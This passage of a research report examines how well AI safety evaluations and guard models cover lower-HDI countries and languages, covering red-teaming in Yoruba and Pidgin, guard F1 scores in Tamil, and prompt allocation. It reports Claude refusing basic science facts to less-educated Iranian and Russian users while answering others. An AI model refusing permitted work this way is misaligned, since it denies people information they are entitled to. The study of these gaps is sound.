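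Students made up 70% of the survey's average sample. In countries where few people go to university, students may differ more from everyone else, so the models' true errors there could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

Prompting the models in the survey's own language helped only a little, reducing errors for 16 societies by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are an especially useful comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the measured difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. A developer could add a lot of Arabic testing and still not notice that its model confuses the norms of two Arabic-speaking countries.

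The models also estimated norms without being told which society to consider. Three of the four gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was the second closest. If the woman in Kano asks in English how to handle a dispute with a neighbour and doesn't mention where she lives, she may get advice that assumes American norms.

The other study, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, January 2026), used a survey in which people in 125 countries guessed how many of their compatriots would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. Four models predicted each country's average guess, and their errors were smaller for richer countries and those with more internet use. Internet use explained 8% to 24% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and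 GDP per head explained 11% to 27%.

These percentages come from separate calculations, each with only one predictor. They can't be added together because rich countries also tend to have more people online.

It isn't clear that scarce training text caused the larger errors. In the fullest version of the task, the prompts included national statistics and the share of people who said they would contribute. Powdthavee and Geiger found that swapping the names of rich and poor countries in these prompts changed the average error by less than one percentage point. The models evidently relied much more on the numbers than on anything they had learned about the country in training. Opinion in poorer countries may simply be harder to predict from such numbers. Powdthavee and Geiger also used ordinary statistical regressions, which don't draw on online text, to make predictions. If those regressions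 also had larger errors in poor countries, training text would be an unlikely explanation.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models imitated a population's values more accurately where GDP per head was higher, which is consistent with both studies.

### Several languages in one country

Singapore has four official languages and a very high HDI, so differences between languages there can't come from differences in national development. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Lost in Localization*) built RabakBench by collecting or generating 1,341 texts in Singlish and translating them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They tested 13 guard models and moderation services on it, and WildGuard's F1 score fell from 78.89% in Singlish to 2.32% in Tamil.

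The formula for F1 uses precision, the share of a guard's warnings that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful texts that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. About 1,027 of the 1,341 texts are unsafe. If all of WildGuard's warnings in Tamil were correct, its F1 of 2.32% would mean that it caught only about 12 of the unsafe texts.

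High scores on RabakBench are less informative because 76.6% of its texts are unsafe. A program that flagged every text would have a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of 87%, which is higher than the average for any of the 13 systems. A guard could therefore score well while blocking most harmless messages.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9% | 68.8% | 39.0% | 2.3% |
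| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5% | 0.6% | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5% | 54.2% | 65.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |

The amount of text in a language can't explain all of this. Amazon's guard failed almost completely in Chinese, one of the best-resourced languages, while Llama Guard 4 did best in Tamil. The languages a company builds its product for probably matter more.

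The translations are imperfect substitutes for the originals. GPT-4o mini produced them using examples that language experts had approved, and it may have softened some of the Tamil texts. Softening probably doesn't explain WildGuard's score, because Qwen3Guard still flagged most of the harmful Tamil texts, though it might also have flagged many harmless ones. Separately, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) objects that RabakBench's texts come from web forums and mostly reflect how people talk to each other, not to a chatbot.

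*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in Nigeria, using chatbots instead of guards. The researchers wrote or adapted 400 harmful English requests about Nigerian ethnic groups, politics and everyday life, and translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. Native speakers graded a sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language. The table gives the percentage that were harmful and, for Yoruba, the percentage that showed the model had understood the request.

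| Model | English | Pidgin | Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Averaged over the six models, 26% of answers were harmful in English, 31% in Pidgin and 19% in Yoruba. Yoruba looks safest mainly because four of the models understood so little of it. Of the two that understood most requests, GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Yoruba as in English, while Gemini gave them about half as often.

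The comprehension scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% in English, a language it certainly understands. It refused 47% of the English requests, so graders may have counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. But Gemini refused 69% of the English requests and scored 98%, so graders can't have treated its refusals the same way.

With samples of 120, a difference between two languages has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's increase in Yoruba is clearly real, as are the 15-point increases in Pidgin for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. GPT-4o mini's five-point increase in Pidgin could be chance.

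### The user's own country

Researchers could test whether living in a poorer country makes a model less safe to use by sending the same harmful English requests on behalf of users from different countries and counting the harmful answers. No such test with users from lower-HDI countries appears to have been published, though one may exist.

The nearest study is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's country and education, but kept the questions the same and always in English. The table shows how many science questions the 2024 version of Claude Opus answered correctly, averaged over a male and a female user.

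| User | United States | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | 95.1% | 92.1% | 95.5% |
| Less educated | 92.0% | 80.0% | 83.8% |

When users were described as highly educated, Claude scored about three percentage points lower with an Iranian biography than with an American one, and no lower with a Chinese biography. For less educated users, the gap between the Iranian and American biographies was 12 points. GPT-4 showed no such difference between countries. A test that described only highly educated users would have missed most of the problem in Claude.

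Some of the wrong answers were refusals. Claude refused to give less educated users from Iran or Russia basic facts about subjects such as nuclear power and women's health, but gave the same facts to other users. The refusals protected nobody, because these are exam questions.

The experiment provides little evidence about lower-HDI countries. Iran and China are both in the high HDI band. One biography is of a scientist from Mumbai, but she writes broken English, so her results can't separate the effect of her country from that of her language. The biographies of less educated people are also caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots increasingly remember details about their users, which could reveal the same information without an introduction.

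Newer models react to where people come from, but not always to the disadvantage of poorer countries. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose between requesters from richer and poorer regions. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from the poorest countries. Llama and Gemma chose the person from the Global South in only 11% to 13% of comparisons, even when the two countries had equal incomes. The study tested fairness, and a model that favours Nigerians when allocating resources might still give them harmful advice.

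Dialect could also reveal a user's country. Pidgin comes closest to a test of this because it takes much of its vocabulary from English. Four of the six models in the Nigerian study were less safe in Pidgin, but it is a separate language, so the result may not apply to someone who writes standard English with a few Nigerian expressions. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B gave toxic answers to 47.0% of unsafe Singlish prompts, compared with 16.3% on ToxiGen, an older English test. The two tests used different prompts and automatic graders, so dialect may explain only part of that gap.

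### From a difference to its cause

When researchers change only the country's name, any change in the answers must come from the name, apart from chance and grading errors. GlobalLies therefore establishes that naming Eswatini instead of the United States makes Llama more likely to write a false article, but it can't establish that low development is the reason. Poorer countries also tend to have less written about them online and less famous politicians, and no experiment can change a country's HDI while keeping everything else the same.

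Countries whose text volume doesn't match their development could help separate these explanations. Brazil produced over eight times as many geotagged tweets per person as Germany in 2019, despite a lower HDI. If training on more text from a country makes models protect it better, Brazil should do better in GlobalLies than its HDI predicts, and Germany worse. In a similar test across languages, Khan and colleagues found no significant link between a language's misinformation rate and its share of a large web corpus. With only eight languages, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant.

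Translating the same texts also shows that language affects a particular guard or chatbot. Chua and colleagues show that WildGuard fails in Tamil, but not whether it had seen too little Tamil or its makers had never trained it to recognise harmful Tamil. Only the second problem would be easy to fix without collecting more general text. Retraining WildGuard on a modest set of labelled Tamil examples would help identify the cause.

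The Nigerian study already has most of the material for a combined test. Anyanwu and colleagues adapted 172 of their requests from older English datasets by putting in Nigerian groups, places and institutions. Running the original and Nigerian versions in English, Pidgin and Yoruba would show how much of the gap comes from the language, how much comes from the country, and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

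## Where does the analogy between social-media text and safety evaluation fail?

Social-media text and safety evaluations can both be mistaken for evidence about people everywhere. A researcher who collects tweets gets too many from rich, well-connected countries but may still report the result as what "people" think. Similarly, a developer who tests a model mostly in English learns about much the same countries but may still call the model safe for everyone. Collecting more tweets or testing more English prompts would make the results more precise but wouldn't add the missing people. If the analogy held completely, a country's shortage of online text would roughly indicate how little its people can rely on published safety results.

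### Where the two are the same data

Researchers often build hate-speech detection test sets out of tweets, so in this area the link between social-media text and safety evaluation is more than an analogy. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 hate-speech datasets in eight languages and found that Twitter was by far the most common source. They traced tweet authors in the English, Spanish and Arabic sets to countries, using coordinates or profile locations. They then compared each country's share of the data with its share of Twitter users, of Facebook and Instagram users, and of all speakers of the language.

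| Language | More than their share | Less than their share | Correlation with Twitter's own country shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | US, UK, Australia, Canada | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 0.99 |
| Spanish | Spain, Chile | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 0.43 |
| Arabic | Jordan, and less strongly Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 0.21 |

The English datasets closely reproduce Twitter's imbalance, as the analogy predicts. They may also make it worse, because a correlation of 0.99 still allows large gaps between a country's share of users and its share of authors in the datasets. Suppose four countries supply 40%, 10%, 5% and 5% of English-speaking Twitter users, but 60%, 13%, 2% and 2% of the authors. The correlation is above 0.99, even though the two smallest countries' shares fall by more than half. Tonneau and colleagues report large gaps of this kind for English.

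In Spanish and Arabic, the choices of a few research teams mattered more. The largest Arabic dataset sampled users in Jordan, and one Spanish team searched for Chilean slang. Jordan and Egypt had nearly the same HDI (about 0.75) in UNDP's 2025 table, but Jordan has far more than its share of the Arabic data and Egypt has less than its share.

The English result has the weakest evidence, because Tonneau and colleagues could locate the writers of only 8% of the posts in the English sets, compared with 27% for Spanish and 52% for Arabic. If the result is right, a classifier trained mainly on American and British tweets could miss insults that a woman in Kano would recognise, since online hate in Nigeria often targets the Fulani, an ethnic group that Americans rarely write about.

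### Text that piles up and tests that people write

People create sets of harmful requests deliberately, but nobody plans how many tweets a country like Nigeria produces, so the amount of text a country posts online is a poor guide to the safety tests in its languages. It is also unclear which kind of text to measure, since the volumes of web text and tweets from each country hardly correlate.

In *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) introduced what they call the first safety set for Albanian, a language with about 7.5 million speakers. It contains 2,951 short prompts written in Albanian, in 11 categories. The team, at Northwestern University in Qatar, had already made similar sets for Kazakh and Chinese. Albanian has a safety set because this experienced team included someone who could write the language, not because Albanians had started writing more online. The same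 happens with single topics, as when an election prompted researchers to collect misinformation in Swahili that nobody had collected in French.

A defender of the development explanation can answer that universities and research grants also come with development. The fullest published case for this is *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, a February 2026 paper led from the University of Cambridge that covers 6,003 languages. The researchers counted the AI models for each language on Hugging Face and collected indicators of development, internet access and existing data. They then used principal component analysis, which condenses many related measures into a few summary scores.

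Two scores captured 58% of the variation. The first, development, mainly reflected the HDI, internet use and education. The second, existing resources, mainly reflected the volume of Common Crawl text, the number of datasets and the number of active Wikipedia editors. Both scores predicted the logarithm of the number of models a language has, with coefficients of 0.215 for development and 0.229 for existing resources. If the logarithm is natural, a language one unit higher on the development score has about 24% more models (e^0.215 = 1.24) than another with the same existing resources.

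This is evidence that development matters beyond its effect on the amount of text. The HDI and text volume also ended up in different scores, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which development produces text and text produces everything else. The method somewhat exaggerates that separation because it is designed to find scores that don't overlap, but the raw correlations form the same two groups.

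The evidence is weaker in two respects. First, when the researchers used a selection procedure to choose among the individual indicators, the significant predictors were the number of speakers, the existence of a Bible translation and the size of two data collections, but no development indicators. Second, the regression predicts the number of models of every kind, and the researchers didn't repeat it for safety tests. They did find that ordinary benchmarks are similarly concentrated in a few languages, which makes it more likely that safety tests are too.

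Some of their other results fit an explanation based on institutions better than one based on wealth. They ranked languages by number of models and fitted the curve

models at rank k = C / k^α

where α sets how fast the numbers fall. Down to about rank 116, α is 0.89, so a language at twice the rank has 46% fewer models. Beyond that point α is 1.69 and the drop is 69%. Nearly all the languages above the break are official languages of states or international bodies, with schools, publishers and administrations that use them.

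Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Wealth evidently makes support for minority languages possible but doesn't guarantee it. The United States and Australia are as rich as France, yet the researchers class every language there except English as left behind. They attribute Europe's better record to the European Union's support for minority languages.

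### Rich societies that waited

Taiwan got its own safety test later than its wealth and technology industry would suggest. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 400 prompts, published in March, as the first standard safety test for Taiwan. Chinese had long been the second most common language in safety research, but existing test sets missed much of what people in Taiwan encounter, such as a local fraud in which scammers tell victims to go to a cash machine to cancel an instalment payment.

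Hsu and colleagues, most of whom work at the research arm of the chip company MediaTek, also built a guard model for these risks. On scams, its F1 score was 0.66 higher than that of Granite Guardian, a general-purpose guard of the same size. The advantage is probably smaller in real use, because the team wrote the training data and the test around the same six categories.

Researchers often contrast languages that safety evaluations covered late with Bengali and Indonesian, which have purpose-built evaluation sets even though they are spoken in less developed countries. The contrast is less clear in UNDP's 2025 HDI scores.

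| Place | HDI | Band | Purpose-built safety sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not listed | – | One, from 2026 |
| Albania | 0.810 | Very high | One, from 2026 |
| Indonesia | 0.728 | High | IndoSafety, from 2025 |
| Bangladesh | 0.685 | Medium | BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench, from 2026 |

UNDP doesn't publish a score for Taiwan, though its income and life expectancy would surely put it in the very high band. Albania is above that band's threshold by only 0.010 and is much poorer than most of Western Europe. Of the four cases, only Bengali involves a lower-HDI country; Indonesia isn't one. Many Bengali speakers live in India, which was also in the medium band in that table and reached the high band only in the 2026 edition. The dates don't put Bengali ahead of Taiwan or Albania either.

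The four cases therefore show only that wealth doesn't bring early coverage, not that poorer societies do as well as rich ones. Bengali has about 30 times as many speakers as Albanian, so one would expect it to attract more researchers at the same level of development.

BengaliMoralBench shows what a lower-HDI society can produce. According to Mustafa and Wu, 30 Bengali speakers wrote its 3,000 items by hand. The subjects include manners during power cuts and the difference between zakat, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. A benchmark translated from English would be unlikely to include either subject.

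Older hate-speech research has a similar exception. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a 2020 detection competition whose organisers chose German, along with Hindi, as a language with fewer resources than English. The datasets that Tonneau and colleagues surveyed included 12 in Arabic and only seven in German, although German would have had far more than Arabic if development determined the number of datasets.

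### Countries, languages and people

For the largest languages, there is no good way to match countries' HDI scores (again from UNDP's 2025 table) with test sets sorted by language.

| Language | A country near the top | A country near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| English | United Kingdom, 0.946 | Nigeria, 0.560 |
| Spanish | Spain, 0.918 | Honduras, 0.645 |
| Arabic | United Arab Emirates, 0.940 | Yemen, 0.470 |

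A new Arabic safety set could come from either end of this range, and a catalogue sorted by language would count it the same way. The linguistic-hierarchy researchers assign each language a central point on the map and use that area's development statistics. This works for Breton but not for English, because no single point can represent both London and Lagos.

A word can be harmless in one country and hateful in another. "Paki" is an ordinary abbreviation in Pakistan and a racial slur in Britain. The Spanish verb *fregar* can be misogynistic in Spain but not in Ecuador. Annotators have to know where a text comes from to label such words correctly. Tonneau and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets include the origin of both the texts and the annotators, and that the two at least partly match. None of the English datasets includes both. For one English dataset,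 48% of the annotators were in Venezuela.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by pairing each language with a country, as Tonneau and colleagues did, so that English in Nigeria, unlike English as a whole, can be assigned an HDI score. But even a perfect match would leave the risk of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from the averages of their groups.

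Suppose that in every country, a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 10% of requests in local languages. In the poorer of two countries, mainly the well educated are online, and 90% of requests are in English. In the richer country, nearly everyone is online, and half the requests are in English.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in English | 90% | 50% |
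| Harmful answers, English | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful answers, local languages | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers, national average | 2.8% | 6.0% |

In both countries, a person who writes in a local language gets harmful answers five times as often as one who writes in English. Yet the national averages make the poorer country look safer. If that country connected its villages to the internet and the new users wrote in local languages, its average would get worse, even though the model hadn't changed and existing users were no less safe.

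A national HDI score also hides differences between people within a country. Nigeria's score of 0.560 applies equally to a lawyer in Lagos who uses a chatbot in English all day, a woman in Kano, and someone with no phone, although only the first two can get a harmful answer directly. Regional HDI scores would separate Lagos from Kano, but not the woman from a professor who lives across the street.

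National figures are still appropriate for questions about countries, such as when a foundation wants to know which ones lack research groups. They are misleading when used to identify who is at risk.

### Describing speech and looking for failures

People usually want a corpus to resemble the speech it comes from, but those who build safety datasets often skew their samples on purpose. In *Annihilate Hates (Task 4, HASOC 2023)*, Ghosh, Senapati and Pal started from contentious Facebook and YouTube posts because the comments under them were more likely to contain hate speech. Of the 2,099 comments they collected in the Indian language Bodo, 1,225 (58%) were hateful or offensive. If one comment in 200 were hateful in ordinary use, a random sample of that size would have contained about ten hateful comments, far too few to train or test a classifier.

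The Taiwanese set is just as artificial. Half of its prompts are harmful, and the other half are harmless but look similar. For example, one prompt spreads a rumour that eating shrimp with lemon produces arsenic, and its partner debunks it. This is a good test of whether a guard can distinguish prompts by meaning, but it doesn't measure how often such rumours circulate.

A representation ratio of 1 is an odd target for a safety set. If a developer divided 10,000 prompts among the world's languages in proportion to their speakers, Albanian would get nine. Nine prompts are too few to learn much about a model, however few people speak the language. A test's precision depends on how many prompts it has, so a language with few speakers needs about as many as a widely spoken one.

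Proportional shares may be the wrong goal for a safety set, but leaving out a population entirely is as serious a fault there as it is in a corpus. Prompt writers find failures only where they look, and they have to know what is dangerous in a place before they can look for it. A safety set should also resemble ordinary use for one purpose, which is measuring how often real users get harmful answers. That requires a fair sample of what people ask, and the gaps in that sample would be much like the gaps in a collection of tweets.

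Some recent models gave harmful answers most often in English, the language with the most tests, so a tester cannot assume that failures are concentrated in the least-tested languages.

### When the smaller language scores higher

A small, careful dataset may be more useful than a large, careless one, so counting prompts or tweets may be the wrong comparison. Mustafa and Wu cite the usual example, an analysis of the HASOC competitions in which the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo and 0.81 in English, although Bodo had the fewest resources of the four languages compared. The analysis attributes Bodo's higher score partly to better annotation.

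The original report by Ghosh and colleagues gives figures for Bodo and two larger Indian languages.

| Language | Comments | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | 5,045 | 0.67 | 0.735 |
| Bodo | 2,099 | 0.81 | 0.857 |
| Bengali | 1,601 | 0.54 | 0.770 |

Assamese had by far the most comments and the lowest score, so the number of comments didn't determine the result. Annotation quality doesn't fully explain it either, because annotators agreed more on the Assamese comments than on the Bengali ones.

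The Bodo comments may simply have been easier to classify. The winning system used a form of logistic regression, a much simpler method than the large language models that other teams used. Another logistic regression, which looked only at which words appeared in a comment, tied for second place with 0.851. For that to work so well, most of the hateful comments must contain words that mark them as hateful, and Ghosh and colleagues say the same about their data. A system could therefore score 0.85 on this test and still miss veiled insults.

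The comparison with English is even less direct, because English wasn't part of the 2023 task. Raihan, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe the next year's competition, which covered English and Bengali, so the 0.81 probably comes from different comments and different teams. The Bodo test also had only 420 comments, so its score has a margin of error of about three points.

An earlier competition provides a fairer comparison because it included all its languages in the same year. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (2021) reports best scores of 0.91 in Marathi, 0.83 in English and 0.78 in Hindi. Marathi has far less data than English, so Bodo's result isn't an isolated case. However, both results are about recognising hateful comments, and classifiers could do this well in a language while chatbots still answered harmful requests in it.

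Volume does have its own effects, which appear when developers train one system on many languages. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained the small model Llama 3 8B on several mixtures of data to detect hate speech in 14 languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for five of the languages.

| Language | Its own data only | All languages, all data | All languages, equal amounts | Similar languages only |
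|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |

Pooling everything helped English and Spanish but seriously harmed the other three languages. The analogy would lead us to expect this pattern, in which what helps the well-represented languages harms the rest.

Equal representation should then have repaired the damage, but it mostly didn't. Bokaei and colleagues write that the balanced mixture returned lower-resource languages to about their starting point or slightly above it, but their own results show Persian, Bengali and Malay still 10 to 15 points down. A shortage of Persian data can't have caused that language's 13-point drop, because the balanced mixture included 2,000 of the 2,060 examples in the full Persian training set.

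Mixing each language only with those that had transferred well to it raised all five scores. Bokaei and colleagues chose these groups using earlier results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the gains, but two other models showed the same pattern. Across all the pairs they tested, similarity between two languages predicted transfer best, and differences in dataset size mattered less. For a developer with little Hausa text, which languages to add could therefore matter more than the total amount of text. None of the 14 languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, and it is unclear whether Arabic, a distant relative of Hausa, would be close enough to help.

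## How should a safety evaluation be divided among populations?

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 safety prompts and must divide them among populations. It could allocate them in proportion to each population's online text, size or number of AI users, or it could give every language an equal share.

Dunn and Adams's regional figures would give sub-Saharan Africa 260 prompts by web text, 610 by Twitter text and 1,010 by population. Dividing by AI users requires an estimate of how many people there use AI. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used Microsoft's data to estimate that 9.9% of working-age people use AI in countries where a low-resource language dominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. If the lower rate held throughout sub-Saharan Africa and the higher one everywhere else, the region would have about 5% of the world's users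 and get 500 prompts:

0.101 × 9.9 / (0.101 × 9.9 + 0.899 × 21.3) = 0.05

The result of an equal division depends on which languages the developer includes. If it included all 7,000 or so, each would get one or two prompts. The table assumes a test in 50 languages, ten of them from sub-Saharan Africa, and splits the region's prompts evenly among those ten under every rule. It also assumes that the model's true unsafe-response rate, r, is 5% everywhere. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a rate measured with n prompts, is then

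√(r(1 − r) / n)

| Rule | Prompts for the region | Standard error, region | Prompts per language | Standard error, one language | Chance of no harmful answers in one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 260 | 1.35 points | 26 | 4.3 points | 26% |
| AI users | 500 | 0.97 points | 50 | 3.1 points | 8% |
| Twitter text | 610 | 0.88 points | 61 | 2.8 points | 4% |
| Population | 1,010 | 0.69 points | 101 | 2.2 points | 0.6% |
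| Equal per language | 2,000 | 0.49 points | 200 | 1.5 points | Under 0.1% |

Allocating prompts by population instead of by web text gives the region nearly four times as many prompts but only halves the error, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. Splitting those prompts among ten languages makes the error for each language more than three times the error for the region. If a model fails on one request in 20, its measured failure rate in a single language could easily fall anywhere between 1% and 9%, even under the population rule. Under the web-text rule, the same model has about a one-in-four chance of a perfect score in any given language.

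The equal division gives the region the most prompts only because the developer chose ten African languages. If it had chosen two, the region would have had 400 prompts. A developer that picks the 50 languages with the most available data would reintroduce the text imbalance. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, also argues that the goal should be to reach people rather than languages, since people may speak the same language differently from one community to the next.

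The best division depends on what the developer wants to know. Equal numbers are best for comparing languages, especially if the developer uses the same 200 requests in each. For a single worldwide rate, the most precise division gives each group prompts in proportion to

population share × √(r(1 − r))

A group where the model fails 20% of the time should therefore get 1.8 times as many prompts per person as one where it fails 5% of the time. The developer has to guess these rates beforehand or run a small first round to estimate them.

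### Reweighting a lopsided test

A developer that already has a lopsided test can correct its average without writing new prompts. It measures the rate in each group separately and then combines the rates using population shares:

overall rate = sum over groups of (population share × unsafe-response rate)

This is equivalent to giving each prompt a weight of

w = population share / prompt share

which is one divided by the group's representation ratio in the test. In the test divided by web text, each sub-Saharan prompt counts 10.1 / 2.6 = 3.9 times and every other prompt counts 0.92 times. If the model gives harmful answers 15% of the time in sub-Saharan Africa and 5% elsewhere, the raw average is 5.3%. The reweighted average is 6.0%, the correct figure for the world's population.

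Reweighting loses some precision because the result depends heavily on a few prompts. Statisticians measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The reweighted test is about as informative as 8,200 prompts that matched the world's population, which is a small loss of precision for a worldwide average. But the rate for sub-Saharan Africa still comes from 260 prompts, and no weighting makes it more precise.

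Weighting can't correct for a language that the test leaves out. If there are no Hausa prompts, there is no Hausa rate to weight. Dropping Hausa and scaling up the other weights assumes that the model is as safe in Hausa as it is on average elsewhere. If that assumption were wrong, the worldwide figure would hardly show it. Hausa speakers are only about 1% of the world's people, so even complying with every harmful request in Hausa would raise the true worldwide rate by only about one percentage point.

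Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, tried to balance text in a similar way. They started with 423 billion words of web pages and wanted each language's corpus to reflect where its internet users live. To set a target for each country, they multiplied its population by its rate of internet access and by the language's share of the country's online text. Their program repeatedly removed 1,000 words from the country furthest above its target until the corpus reached one or two billion words, leaving every country at least a million.

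The published corpora are still far from proportional to population. Mexico and Cuba each supply about 9% of the Spanish words, although Mexico has more than ten times as many people. In the corpus for traditionally English-speaking countries, Ireland supplies slightly more words than the United States. The method seems mainly to have cut the largest contributors to about the same size, which keeps Spain from dominating the Spanish corpus.

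Removing text also can't make up for missing text. Dunn and Adams had less than a billion words for 24 of their 50 corpora, including Hindi and Urdu, and left those unbalanced. They had no corpus in Hausa, Swahili or any other language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Safety testers are better placed because they can pay people to write Hausa prompts.

### Is low use a reason to test less?

Dividing prompts in proportion to each population's number of AI users makes sense because a fault does more harm where more people encounter it. But the harm also depends on how often the model fails. Suppose a million people each make one risky request in English and 100,000 do so in Hausa. If the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the English requests and 10% of the Hausa ones, each language produces 10,000 harmful answers. A test divided by users would still have ten times as many prompts in English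 as in Hausa. The developer also can't know the Hausa failure rate until it has tested Hausa properly.

People may also use AI less in some languages partly because models work badly in them. Misra and colleagues compared countries after adjusting for income per head, electricity, internet access and age structure. They estimate that 10.0% of working-age people use AI in countries where low-resource languages dominate, and that 12.1% would do so without the language disadvantage. They describe this 2.1-point gap as a shortfall of about 20%, which is relative to actual use; relative to expected use, it is 17%.

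The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38% of actual use, and two of the four statistical methods that Misra and colleagues tried gave results compatible with no effect. They reweighted the comparison countries to resemble the low-resource ones, which left an effective sample of only about 21 countries. They didn't adjust for schooling, which could account for some of the gap. Their classification of countries is also questionable. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, while Ivory Coast, where French is also official, counts as low-resource.

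If the estimate is about right, dividing prompts by number of users would give some populations fewer tests because models already serve them badly. In the worked example, sub-Saharan Africa would get about 600 prompts instead of 500 if its use were at the expected level.

The languages people choose create the same problem. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) sampled 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The 54,841 users came from 227 countries and territories, and each had at least five conversations. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know it, and African languages hardly appeared.

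Daepp and Slaughter then compared how much people used each language with how well models of the time scored in it on a general-knowledge test. Most languages in which models scored below about 65 were used less than a hundredth as much as English. Above that level, use rose with the score. The average score was 64.6 for languages of Europe and the Americas but 41.3 for the five African languages compared. This fits the idea that people switch to English when a model is poor in their own language, though the study can't establish the cause. People who were online and had tried a chatbot several times may also have known more English than their compatriots.

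For the woman in Kano, this makes English prompts about Nigeria more important, but Hausa prompts are still needed. Models have improved since 2024, and if a new one handles Hausa well, people may start using it in Hausa before a test based on last year's use includes any Hausa prompts.

People in different countries also use AI for different things. Schoolwork was the main use in two-thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries (a correlation of −0.64 with income per head), while leisure use was more common in richer ones (0.69). A test meant to resemble ordinary use in lower-HDI countries should therefore include more homework questions and fewer requests for entertainment. These figures may partly reflect who adopts AI first, since students in poor countries could have started using it earlier than other people there.

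The number of people who use a language with AI is an even worse guide to which languages jailbreak tests should cover. The Frontier Model Forum recommends broader language coverage for these tests because an attacker can choose any language, including one with hardly any users. User numbers are more helpful after testing, when a developer has to estimate the total harm and decide which faults to fix first.

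### Averages and worst cases

Even a well-divided test can mislead if the developer reports only one average. Yong and colleagues illustrated this by adding worst-case scores to the 2023 XSafety results. The scores are percentages of safe answers, and the averages include English.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Language with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 | Bengali |
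| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.5 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT has the best average safety, but PaLM-2 has the best worst case. Neither figure is enough for a particular user to choose a model, because the safer one depends on the language. PaLM-2 was safer in Bengali, for example, and ChatGPT was safer in Japanese.

Yong and colleagues warn that Vicuna's average could give a false sense of safety. That is unlikely in this comparison, because Vicuna's average is already the lowest of the four. The danger is greater when a developer reports only one model and readers have nothing to compare its average with.

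Worst-case scores can mislead too, because a developer could improve its score by leaving out a difficult language. Llama-2's lowest score is slightly better than ChatGPT's, but only because Llama-2 has no scores in Bengali or Arabic, which it didn't support. In the eight languages that both models cover, ChatGPT's lowest score is 79.0 and Llama-2's is 63.5.

Chance also makes the language with the worst score look less safe than it is. Suppose a model's true unsafe-response rate is 5% in all 50 languages. With 200 prompts in each language, the highest measured rate will typically be about 8.5%, and with 26 prompts in each, about 15%. Grading errors can have the same effect, since the language with the worst score may be the one in which the judge model makes the most mistakes. A developer should retest that language with new prompts before drawing conclusions.

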